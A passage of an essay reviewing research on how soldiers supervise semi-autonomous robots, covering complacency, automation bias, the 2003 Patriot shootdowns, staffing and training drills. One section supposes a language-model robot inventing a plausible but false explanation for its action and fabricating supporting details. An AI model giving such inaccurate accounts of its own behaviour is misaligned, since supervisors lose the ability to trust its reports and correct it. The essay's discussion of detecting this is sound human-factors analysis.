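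Speech lets soldiers keep their eyes on the road, but it brings a different problem. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) had 45 people play a fishing game in which two drones obeyed spoken commands and three others reported on the fish. They modelled the game on the work of a tactical coordinator on a Navy aircraft. When a drone couldn't drop its line, one group heard only that there was an error, a second heard that it was a deployment error, and a third also heard that the drone had run out of spotted bait.

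The group with the fullest reports had a significantly higher workload than the group with the shortest, especially in mental demand and time pressure. They were no better at answering questions about the situation, and their fishing scores didn't differ significantly. Bond and colleagues think the constant stream of long reports probably raised workload because participants had to wait for a gap to give a command. This would also explain the contrast with the Squad Member displays, since the students in the 2015 experiment could ignore icons they didn't want, while participants waiting for a voice to finish couldn't easily ignore it.

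The fuller reports may have helped. People who heard them caught no wrong fish and used less fishing equipment than the group with the shortest reports. They may have acted more precisely because they knew why a command had failed. These findings come from comparisons added to the main analysis, so they need repeating.

In the same experiment, people who wrote their own voice commands averaged 57% fishing accuracy, compared with 39% for those who had to learn a fixed set, and they were less frustrated. The researchers suggest that writing the commands taught people how the drones worked. Technical problems had removed six people from that group, which may have made its results look better than they should. Even so, a squad might learn more about its robot from setting up the commands than from listening to explanations on patrol.

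Information can also reduce effort when people need it to do the job. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using a tablet to direct nine real robots to move objects. The students reported the most effort when the tablet gave them no feedback about the robots or their partner, but their ratings of mental demand didn't differ significantly. They were directing robots in front of them, so the feedback told them things they already wanted to know.

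Explanations have had drawbacks in other decision tasks. The review describes an experiment by Helldin and others in which people identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Information about the accuracy of its sensors and its uncertainty helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. The added accuracy may be worth the delay for an analyst at a desk, but a soldier guarding a road would have less time to watch it.

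A reasonable display for a supervisor would therefore keep the robot's current action on the screen and show its reasons only when the soldier asks. It would draw attention to a prediction only if the soldier might need to act on it, for example because the cart will arrive too late or leave the rear unguarded. None of these experiments tested such a display with soldiers who also had a road to watch.

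### Explanations that might be untrue

The Squad Member experiments used simulated robots, and the researchers controlled what the robots did and displayed, so they could make each explanation match the action. A robot that uses a language model can compose its own explanation in ordinary words, but that explanation may sound convincing without describing what made the robot act. For example, a cart might turn back because dust has covered a sensor but report enemy shelling as the reason. A soldier who believed the report would be wrong about the enemy and wouldn't know that the sensor needs cleaning.

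A more detailed explanation won't necessarily expose such a mistake, because a model that can invent a reason can also invent details to support it. The soldier needs something to compare the explanation with, such as the camera picture or the sensor's fault signal. Checking an explanation takes more attention than reading it, and the soldier might not check a plausible one at all, particularly if the robot is usually right.

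The sessions were also short. The 2015 experiment took about two hours, including 45 minutes of training, so the students had little time to become bored with the explanations or learn which ones they could skip. A better test would have soldiers guard a road over several days with a robot that occasionally fails and that gives true explanations, gives plausible but false ones, or reports only its current action. Researchers could count how often the soldiers stepped in when they should have, interrupted a robot that was working properly, or missed something on the road.

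## Why do people miss the errors of a robot that is usually right?

A supervisor can miss a robot's error because their attention has faded, they are busy with their own task, they accept the robot's report without weighing it, or they have lost track of what the robot is doing. Each cause needs a different remedy, but an observer can't tell the cause from the missed error alone. A rest may help a soldier who has stared at a quiet screen for an hour, but it won't help one who is wide awake and busy watching the road.

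### Four ways to miss an error

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and it declines quickly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth was studying why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and to press a key when it took an occasional double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second.

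Rarity itself also makes errors easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone supervising a robot that seldom errs is doing the same kind of search.

People usually become complacent about a robot only when they also have another task. A soldier who has learned that the robot is generally right checks it less often and spends the time watching the road, which seems more useful.

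Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own judgment of the evidence. For example, a soldier may look at a picture of a man with a rifle and still treat him as harmless because the screen labels him "harmless".

The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who used to do a job and now only supervise it. A soldier who steers a robot through a building knows which doors it has passed. If the robot drives itself and then stops in a corridor, the soldier has to work out where it is before judging whether it should have stopped.

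*Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge's essay mainly about industrial plants, explains why these problems tend to occur together. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves people mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, as Mackworth found, and they are poorly prepared to take over because skills fade without practice and it takes time to understand the situation. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than the job normally requires. A supply cart, for instance, is likely to get stuck on the worst ground of the route, and the soldier who has to free it may not have steered it for weeks.

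Bainbridge also pointed out that people can't check a machine's decisions one by one when it decides faster than they do, or from more information. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### The experiment that measured complacency

Pilots and accident investigators talked about complacency long before anyone measured it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In their first experiment, 24 people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

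For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or nine faults caught in every 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People whose software was constant caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose software varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes, once people had had time to learn what to expect.

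In a second experiment, 16 people watched the gauges with nothing else to do. They caught nearly all the faults that the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Their sessions were as long as those in the first experiment, so fading vigilance can't explain the poor results there. The other two tasks must have mattered, so a supervisor who also has to guard a road may miss a robot's errors.

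Even the better software in this simulator made about one miss every five minutes, far more often than an army would accept from a robot in service. A real robot's errors would have to be rarer, so its supervisors would also face the difficulty of noticing rare events.

### Smoother routine, worse recovery

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to test whether automation that improves routine work leaves people less able to deal with a failure. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. If the same is true of robots in a squad, the squad has to decide whether routine performance or the ability to handle a failure matters more.

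The harm was most likely when the software went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. A robot that reports "two people in the courtyard, one armed" leaves the soldier to decide what to do about them. If the robot recommends the north door, the soldier can agree without considering who is in the courtyard.

The trade-off may be weaker among experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) didn't find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. A rifleman who supervises a robot on top of his main duties probably resembles the laboratory volunteers more than the plant operators.

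Limiting automation to a middle level may only partly help. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which a middle level helped people notice what was around them but didn't improve their understanding of it.

### A convoy with a fallible guide

Wright and colleagues then tested whether people are less willing to accept a machine's mistakes when it gives its reasons. They used RoboLeader, the convoy software from the 2013 experiment on divided attention. In each of two experiments, 60 volunteers ran a similar convoy through three missions of about half an hour each, again while searching camera views for threats. The researchers dismissed five other volunteers who fell asleep.

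RoboLeader suggested a detour six times per mission, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could tell which ones from the commander's messages, for example if the commander had reported that a danger on the original route was over. The simulation paused until the participant accepted or rejected the suggestion, so participants didn't have to watch for threats while thinking about the route.

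Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. One recommended a detour without a reason, another added the reason, such as a possible bomb, and the third also gave the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or four. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the planned route. In the second experiment, it showed them on both routes, and the messages that gave reasons also listed each danger and how much weight it had.

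| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers shown on planned route only** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Dangers shown on both routes** | | | |
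| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, the software's suggestions were wrong a third of the time. People accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when they came without reasons, and about a fifth when they came with one. They rejected hardly any more of the right suggestions, so the reasons helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. People who saw a reason such as "possible bomb" probably remembered the message that had cleared it. They took no longer to decide and found as many threats as they did without reasons.

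Also showing the age of the report undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, or that it was ambiguous and so encouraged them to defer to the software. Overload seems unlikely, since this group reported less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only the reason. Ambiguity is the better explanation, because a soldier who reads that a bomb report is four hours old still doesn't know whether the bomb is there, and may assume that the software has taken the report's age into account.

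The people who made the best decisions in the first experiment gave the software the lowest trust ratings, which should worry anyone who evaluates robots by questionnaire. A separate questionnaire on complacent attitudes to automation also didn't predict who would accept wrong suggestions, so a squad leader couldn't have used it to choose a supervisor.

In the second experiment, showing people the reasons for suggestions made no reliable difference. People could already see the dangers on both routes, so the reasons added little to what they knew. In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that people who knew more about their surroundings rejected more suggestions, whatever reasoning they saw.

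She concludes that more information of this kind may offset some of the harm from ambiguous explanations. But the second group also rejected about three to four times as many correct suggestions and made fewer correct decisions overall. The comparison is rough because the second group was made up of different people and had the harder task of comparing two routes. Still, a trainer who counted only how often people accepted wrong suggestions would have praised them for becoming more suspicious, even though their judgment hadn't improved.

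### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, can classify what its radar detects and either recommend launching a missile or launch one itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

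According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system had classified the object by its flight path. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

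The missing reply seemed to confirm the missile classification, but an aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. It also found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

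Automation bias explains this error better than boredom or a second task does, because the crew were alert and looking at the right symbol. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms. But the word "bias" may be unfair to people who had a minute to decide and believed that waiting could kill them.

People were less directly involved in the decision to fire on the Hornet. US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an unofficial account, the battery's system was in automatic mode and fired when its crew followed an order to make the launchers ready. If so, nobody had to approve that particular shot.

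A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole Iraq campaign. It reported in a 2005 summary that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust its software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but the task force counted only nine enemy ballistic missiles in the campaign, compared with 41,000 sorties by friendly coalition aircraft.

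With those numbers, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so almost a third of its missile alarms would be for friendly aircraft. An operator who knows that the system classifies 99.99% of aircraft correctly could easily believe that an alarm is almost certainly true.

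The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. The same arithmetic will apply to infantry robots wherever they search for a few fighters among many civilians.

### When is it sensible not to check?

Some researchers, including Neville Moray in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), argue that people who miss a machine's errors may be using their attention well. Someone with several things to watch should look least often at the one that seldom needs attention, and will sometimes miss an event there as a result. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to know how often they looked and how often they should have. The 1993 experiment recorded which faults people caught, not how often they looked.

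The best rate of checking depends on what an error would cost. If a robot is wrong with probability $e$, a check reveals the error with probability $d$, an uncorrected error costs $L$ and each check costs $C$, checking is worthwhile when

$$e\,d\,L > C$$

Suppose a robot is wrong about one room in 50, and a soldier who must also watch the road can always spot the error by studying the robot's picture of the room for five seconds. Catching one error then takes 50 checks on average, or a little over four minutes of not watching the road. That is too long if the errors involve misplaced chairs, but it may be worth it if they involve gunmen.

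In the first convoy experiment, the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Wrongly accepting the suggestion therefore meant an unnecessary detour, while wrongly rejecting it could have sent the convoy towards a bomb. Accepting was the safer choice for someone who was unsure, but the researchers scored it as complacent.

Moray's objection makes it harder to blame people for missing errors, but doesn't make the errors less dangerous. It also depends on the supervisor knowing how often the robot is wrong. In the example, a soldier who checks every tenth room will find one of the robot's errors only about once in 500 rooms, and so may be slow to notice if the robot gets worse.

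### Giving some of the work back

Since people lose track of jobs they no longer do, one remedy is to hand the job back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with similar flight tasks in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). For about 40 minutes, people caught few of the problems the software missed. The researchers then had some of them watch the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the software took over again, those people caught significantly more of the problems it missed than people who hadn't been given the task back. Having a soldier steer a self-driving cart for part of each route, at a quiet time, might have the same effect.

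Adaptive automation makes such changes according to how busy the person is. Wilson and Russell tested it in 2007 with people who controlled simulated drones while software estimated their workload from brain, heart and eye signals. Help that arrived when the signals indicated a high load improved performance more than help at random moments, and setting the threshold separately for each person improved it further. The experiment measured how well people did the task, though, and a system that takes over work whenever a soldier is busy could leave more automation unwatched when the soldier is least able to check it.

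*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied how such handovers should happen. At the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator (responding to lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel). The laboratory considers real-time measurement of workload too unreliable for now, so the software used a model of how demanding each combination of tasks was. The software took over a task when the modelled load was too high and gave one back when the load was too low.

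Each aviator flew four ten-minute blocks. In two of them the software reassigned tasks automatically, and in the other two it only suggested changes. In one block of each pair, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for reassigning tasks.

| | No panel, software decides | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, software decides | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
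| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Looking at the fuel task while software ran it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators understood the situation better when they decided for themselves whether to switch on the software. This is the clearest result, but one of the test questions asked which tasks the software had run, and people who had switched it on would naturally remember. Asking for a soldier's consent before a handover also seems sensible for a squad, as long as the soldier can delay answering.

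Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the panel during demanding work, because they conclude that it raised workload, hurt multitasking and made people worse at prediction. The case for hiding it is weak, because the averages they publish mostly contradict those conclusions. With the panel, aviators multitasked more efficiently and predicted better, and their own workload ratings barely changed, although their understanding was lower.

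The researchers treat fewer looks at an automated task as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But complacency would also reduce looking, and the software performed at only about 80% on the fuel task. The experiment can't show whether adaptive automation helps people catch software errors, because it didn't count the errors that the aviators missed and had no block without adaptive automation.

### Varying reliability and forcing checks

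A rough calculation from the 1993 results suggests that letting a machine's reliability vary could reduce the number of faults that person and machine both miss, even if the machine misses more on its own. In the group with constant, highly reliable software, the software missed two faults in 16. If people caught a third of those, about 1.3 in 16 went undetected. The variable software missed 4.5 in 16 on average, but people caught 82% of those, so only about 0.8 went undetected.

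The advantage depends on people continuing to catch errors at that rate, even though they had about five times as many to catch. A soldier who also has to watch a road may not be able to do that. Deliberately making a robot worse on patrol would also be hard to defend to anyone the robot harmed. Trainers can instead plant failures in an exercise. On patrol, the robot could alert its supervisor when dusk or dust has made it less reliable.

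A squad could also require someone to check each action before the robot takes it. The convoy experiments had a similar check, since participants had to accept or reject every suggestion. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons for the suggestions still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Requiring approval is a poor check if the person has nothing to compare the suggestion with.

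Checks work better when they make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from software that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation, but they still followed some of it. They also liked the most effective designs least.

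A robot at a doorway could show the soldier the picture first and its label, "harmless", only after the soldier has judged the picture. That takes longer than pressing a button, and the soldier isn't watching the road meanwhile. A squad could save such checks for decisions where a mistake could kill someone, and let the robot sort objects such as chairs unchecked.

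## How should squads be organised and trained to supervise a robot?

To have a soldier check the robot's riskiest decisions, a squad has to take that soldier off another task. While the robot is moving or close to people, it probably needs one soldier who watches nothing else and a second who guards the first. A parked robot may need only regular glances. Training can make those glances more useful, mainly by letting soldiers experience the robot's failures before those failures could do real harm.

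### Three ways to staff a robot

The simplest arrangement is to make one of the squad's nine soldiers a dedicated operator who only runs the robot. Someone looking at a screen can't see who is coming up behind, so a teammate has to stay close and keep watch. In a fire team of four, that leaves two people to shoot or move. The squad loses the operator's rifle for the whole patrol and most of the use of the teammate's rifle whenever the robot is working.

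If a rifleman runs the robot as an extra duty, the squad nominally keeps nine rifles. The rifleman is supposed to look up often enough to stay safe, and has no guard except a neighbour who happens to notice. The squad also loses watching time. In the earlier example, one ten-second look a minute left the road unwatched for 14 seconds of every 60. A squad leader can easily overlook this loss because every soldier is still in position.

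A separate robotics section brings its own operators, so the squad doesn't have to divert soldiers or their attention to running the robot. However, the squad has to request the robot and may not get it when it wants it. The section must also guard its operators itself or borrow riflemen from the squad, which would leave the squad with fewer people.

### The robotics platoon at Fort Benning

The US Army tried a version of the third arrangement at Fort Benning, Georgia, then named Fort Moore. In September 2023 it chose an experimental infantry company there to form its first robotics platoon. Young and Winstead describe a platoon of 18 infantry soldiers, with four in the headquarters, five running drones and nine running ground robots.

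The ground section had nine soldiers, as many as a rifle squad, and five ground robots. It consisted of a leader and three teams, each with an ORIGIN, a wheeled robot that usually carried a machine gun. In each team, one soldier drove the ORIGIN and the team leader fired its gun. Two of the teams had a third soldier who steered a robot dog, or flew a small drone when the dog wasn't needed.

The drone operators stayed behind the forward troops for protection, but Young and Winstead don't mention anyone guarding the soldiers who ran the ground robots. In the team of two, one person drives while the other shoots, so probably neither can watch their surroundings. The robots' short radio range also limits how far back their operators can stay. Young and Winstead recommend adding a drone to relay the signal so that the robots can go further, which could also let the operators work from a safer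 place.

For clearing buildings, the robot dog operators joined the lead rifle squad and told it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. The squad gained a scout without losing a rifleman, although it had one more person to protect. This seems a good compromise for a short task, because the operator is close enough to hear what the squad needs.

Another problem was that the platoon's riflemen often opened fire before the robots could make first contact, which defeated the purpose of sending the robots ahead. Young and Winstead want commanders to plan how robots and soldiers will move relative to each other, manage batteries, and assign radio frequencies so that the machines don't jam one another. They also want commanders to choose the platoon's members carefully, from any military specialty, and to book airspace and frequencies as well as land for training. They prefer to keep the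 platoon together and consider it "less optimal" to attach its parts to other units.

These recommendations come from people who ran the experiment, since Young commanded the company. They report that the drones destroyed whole enemy platoons before any soldier fired, but they don't compare this result with that of a similar unit without robots. They call 18 soldiers the smallest number thought to be effective, but they built the platoon around the people and machines they had, so another unit might need more.

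Early plans for tank units also added people along with the robots. Military Times reports that a general outlined a plan for a 14-tank company to gain four robots and ten soldiers.

### Easy to steer, hard to supervise

Project Flytrap 5.0, a multinational exercise on fighting drones, gave soldiers robot work outside their usual duties. In Lithuania in spring 2026, Specialist Arthur Tugman, an infantryman, ran ground robots that carried equipment, soldiers and drones. He called the equipment "very easy to use" because he could turn it on and send it wherever it needed to go, according to the Department of War's *Project Flytrap 5.0 Puts Emerging Tech in Warfighters' Hands* (2026). He said this while the soldiers were still preparing for the simulated battle.

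According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, a platoon sergeant at Fort Moore similarly said that another soldier who was handed the control tablet would know how to use it. Young and Winstead found that soldiers became proficient with all the platoon's equipment in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two.

Soldiers who say a robot was easy to supervise may all be right about the controls. They can judge steering easily, because the robot either goes where they send it or doesn't. But supervision also means noticing when the robot drives to the right place and misses a person standing there. A soldier who doesn't notice the miss may still sincerely report that the robot was easy to supervise.

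Easy controls can lead a squad to supervise badly if its leader decides that anyone can run the robot while doing something else. They also don't solve the problem of handing over, because the next soldier may know how to use the tablet but not know that the camera froze two minutes ago.

### What the training has to cover

The soldier supervising a robot needs to know where that particular robot fails. Trainers can show this by driving it at dusk, over wet ground and through thick trees until it gets into trouble. The soldier can then plan when to look, for instance just before the robot reaches a doorway, instead of checking at even intervals along a route that is mostly safe.

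The squad should agree beforehand on when to stop the robot. A soldier who tries to work out why it has turned unexpectedly before stopping it may act too late. Stopping has its own risks, for instance in a breach lane, so the rules have to suit the task. Soldiers also need to know what the robot does if the radio link drops. It may stop, carry on or try to return, and the squad may lose its view of the area the robot was watching.

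This is different from teaching soldiers to trust the robot completely. Breaking Defense (2021) quotes a speaker who said a robot can't do its job unless the operator has "absolute trust" that it will follow orders at a useful distance. It is reasonable to demand that of the engineers who build the radio link, but it would be poor advice for a supervisor, whose job includes doubting the robot at the right moments.

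### Does training in trust work?

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of training with 30 teams. Two people in each team navigated and took photographs for a simulated drone. An experimenter following a script acted as its pilot, but the two people believed the pilot was software.

Ten teams had calibration training, in which the researchers told them that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and let them experience a delayed reply. Another ten had coordination training, in which the pilot asked for or sent essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The rest had ordinary training. Every team then flew five 40-minute missions, during which the pilot sometimes failed. In one failure, it flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was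 on course.

After the last mission, the teams with calibration training reported more trust in the pilot than the other teams did when asked a single question, but a longer questionnaire showed no reliable difference. They were no better than the ordinary teams at overcoming the pilot's failures. The coordination teams were better at this, even though their training had included no warning about the pilot.

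Johnson and colleagues think calibration training adjusted people's expectations. They may be right, but trust that stays high after several failures isn't necessarily calibrated.

The coordination result is more useful for a squad. One practice mission with a teammate who passed on information early seems to have improved people's work for hours afterwards. But these participants did not also have to guard a road, and a robot that asks for information sooner could interrupt a rifleman at a bad time. An instructor could teach the same habit without making the robot ask more questions. Neither kind of training helped with equipment faults such as a broken message link, so squads probably need to practise handling those separately.

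### Rehearsing with planted failures

Warning soldiers that a robot can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that raised alarms for faults and suggested repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the software could fail, and for about half of them it missed two of the ten faults during training.

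The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the software handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only been warned failed to notice the miss in time, compared with two of the 11 who had seen misses in training. The groups were very small, but chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 times.

The difference had almost disappeared by the next missed fault. By then, the students who had only been warned had learned from a real failure. A soldier on patrol might learn just as quickly, but only after the first miss had put someone in danger.

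The planted misses didn't protect the students against other kinds of error. When the software finally suggested a wrong repair, 74% of them followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the alarm was silent. A trainer who wants a supervisor to catch both missed people and wrong labels therefore has to plant both kinds of error in training.

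Some errors also attract less attention than others. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people watched videos of a robot moving objects and then bet money on whether it would succeed next time. They lost more confidence when the robot froze or dropped something than when it smoothly picked the wrong object, and they mistook some of the wrong choices for successes. A robot that smoothly searches the wrong building is therefore a better test for a squad than a dramatic failure such as a cart in a ditch, though trainers may prefer dramatic failures because they are easy to stage.

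Trainers can also plant too many failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people's trust and checking more than its correct advice did. A few planted failures may therefore be enough, and many could make soldiers refuse to use a robot that works well. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, that training doesn't prevent people from following wrong advice, and that teams are affected as well as individuals. A second watcher may therefore repeat the first one's mistake, especially if both look at the same label.

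### Reviewing the exercise afterwards

In an after-action review, a team discusses what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to keep or change. A robot that went the wrong way usually can't explain why, as a soldier could, so the team has to reconstruct its part from logs and recordings.

Video helps a squad review its training if it records what the supervisor saw as well as what the robot did. The U.S. Army's *The Game Tape Shows All* describes an infantry battalion that uses drone footage in its reviews, much as a sports team would. Footage from above can show that the robot stopped at a wall, but the squad also needs to know whether the stop appeared on the supervisor's screen and whether the supervisor was looking at it.

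*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a richer replay improves such reviews. Each of 66 people supervised two simulated ground robots while counting objects in still pictures. The robots drove themselves but stopped at some hazards, where the person had to take over the driving. They also sometimes marked the wrong vehicles as targets, which the person had to correct. The simulation paused five times per run to test the person's situation awareness.

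After the first run, each person reviewed four moments from it with an experimenter. One group watched a replay that showed their own inputs and used coloured outlines to show whether a robot was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. Another group watched a plain screen recording. A third group only discussed what they had done and what they should have done. Everyone then did a second run on a new map.

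| Average improvement in the second run | Replay with outlines | Plain recording | Talking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Situation awareness | 19% | 10% | 20% |
| Situation awareness, people who began below average | 72% | 22% | 42% |

Chance could easily produce the differences in the first two rows. Dallas and colleagues say in their abstract that awareness improved more with the new replay, but the people who only talked improved just as much. The last row is more promising, though it covers just 28 people and chance would produce differences that large about one time in ten. Low starting scores also make percentage gains look big.

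Across all groups, average awareness rose from 22 to 24 points out of 30, and task performance improved more clearly. Everyone had a review, so practice rather than the reviews may explain both improvements. A squad has little reason to wait for special software, since it can start by talking through the run.

### Who else gets to see the recordings?

A good review needs detailed records. Dallas and colleagues suggest adding eye-tracking or physiological measurements to future reviews. These could show a trainee that they stopped looking at the robot whenever traffic picked up, but a superior could also use them against the trainee when deciding promotions.

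The records are appealing for that purpose because they can predict mistakes, but they show where someone looked and not what they understood. In the life-support experiment, the students who caught the wrong repair had checked 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Yet about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

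Single misses are even weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a soldier who looked at the screen for ten seconds every minute had a 27% chance of seeing a six-second fault. If the faults are independent, a soldier who follows that schedule perfectly will miss three in a row about 39% of the time. The schedule causes those misses, so it would be wrong for a trainer to blame the soldier for them.

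The Army has a fair reason to find out who is good at the work, and it already uses simulated drone training to spot talent. *Fort Benning integrates virtual drone training into OSUT program of instruction* (Snyder, 2026) reports that above-average trainees in a ten-hour course at Fort Benning become candidates for the formal operator course. But soldiers who think every glance is being assessed may look at the screen to improve their record when they should be watching the road, and they may say less in the review. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* makes the related point that pilots' trust in a system depends partly on whether they think it has a legitimate claim to their physiological data.

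A reasonable compromise would be to keep practice recordings within the squad, delete the eye-tracking data after the review, and select operators through separate tests that soldiers know about in advance. An exception for deliberate misconduct, such as switching off the robot's alerts, would be hard to avoid. Trainers should define it narrowly, or soldiers will assume it covers ordinary mistakes.

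### A drill for one squad

The following drill is an illustration based on this evidence. No army is known to have tested it, and its timings are starting points for an exercise.

A nine-soldier squad guards a road in front of a building. An unarmed wheeled robot drives round to the back, parks and watches an alley. It sends an alert when it detects a person, and the alert stays on the screen until someone clears it. One rifleman supervises the robot and also watches the left half of the road. The rifleman beside the supervisor watches the right half and takes over the whole road when necessary.

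| Situation | What the supervisor does | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is driving | Watches only the screen | The neighbour watches the whole road and guards the supervisor |
| The robot is parked | Taps the neighbour, looks for five seconds, taps again; repeats every 30 seconds | The neighbour covers the left half between taps |
| Anyone calls "Robot, stop" | Presses stop at once and asks why afterwards | Stay clear of the robot until the squad leader releases it |
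| The picture freezes or the link drops | Presses stop and calls "Robot blind" | The squad leader sends two soldiers to watch the alley; nobody fetches the robot without an order |
| 20 minutes have passed | Hands over to another trained rifleman | The neighbour watches the whole road during the handover |

The 20-minute limit is a guess based on the flight-simulator experiment, in which people began to miss more of the software's errors after about 20 minutes. Looking at the parked robot takes 18 seconds a minute, including two seconds to switch attention each way, so the neighbour covers for the supervisor for six minutes of each 20-minute turn.

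An alert can go unseen for up to 25 seconds between the operator's looks. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 metres in that time, so the robot should be able to see people at least 50 metres before they reach the squad, which leaves about ten seconds to react. Someone running would arrive much sooner, and a vibrating alert would help. Neither the longer detection range nor the vibration helps if the robot misses the person. If a miss could get someone killed, a soldier should watch the alley too.

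At the handover, the outgoing supervisor describes the robot's position, task, last fault and next move: "Parked at the back door, watching the alley. Picture froze once, ten minutes ago. Stays until we leave." The incoming supervisor repeats this, checks it against the screen and says, "I have the robot." Until then, the outgoing supervisor is responsible for watching it.

In rehearsal, the trainer stages three faults in an order the squad doesn't know: the robot's picture freezes, the robot fails to detect a person, and it labels an armed person harmless. The review then separates the robot's misses from the supervisor's. If several supervisors miss the same alert, the trainer should give them longer to look at the robot's picture, or stop making them watch the left half of the road, before looking for better supervisors.

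## Who is to blame when the supervisor saw only part of what the robot did?

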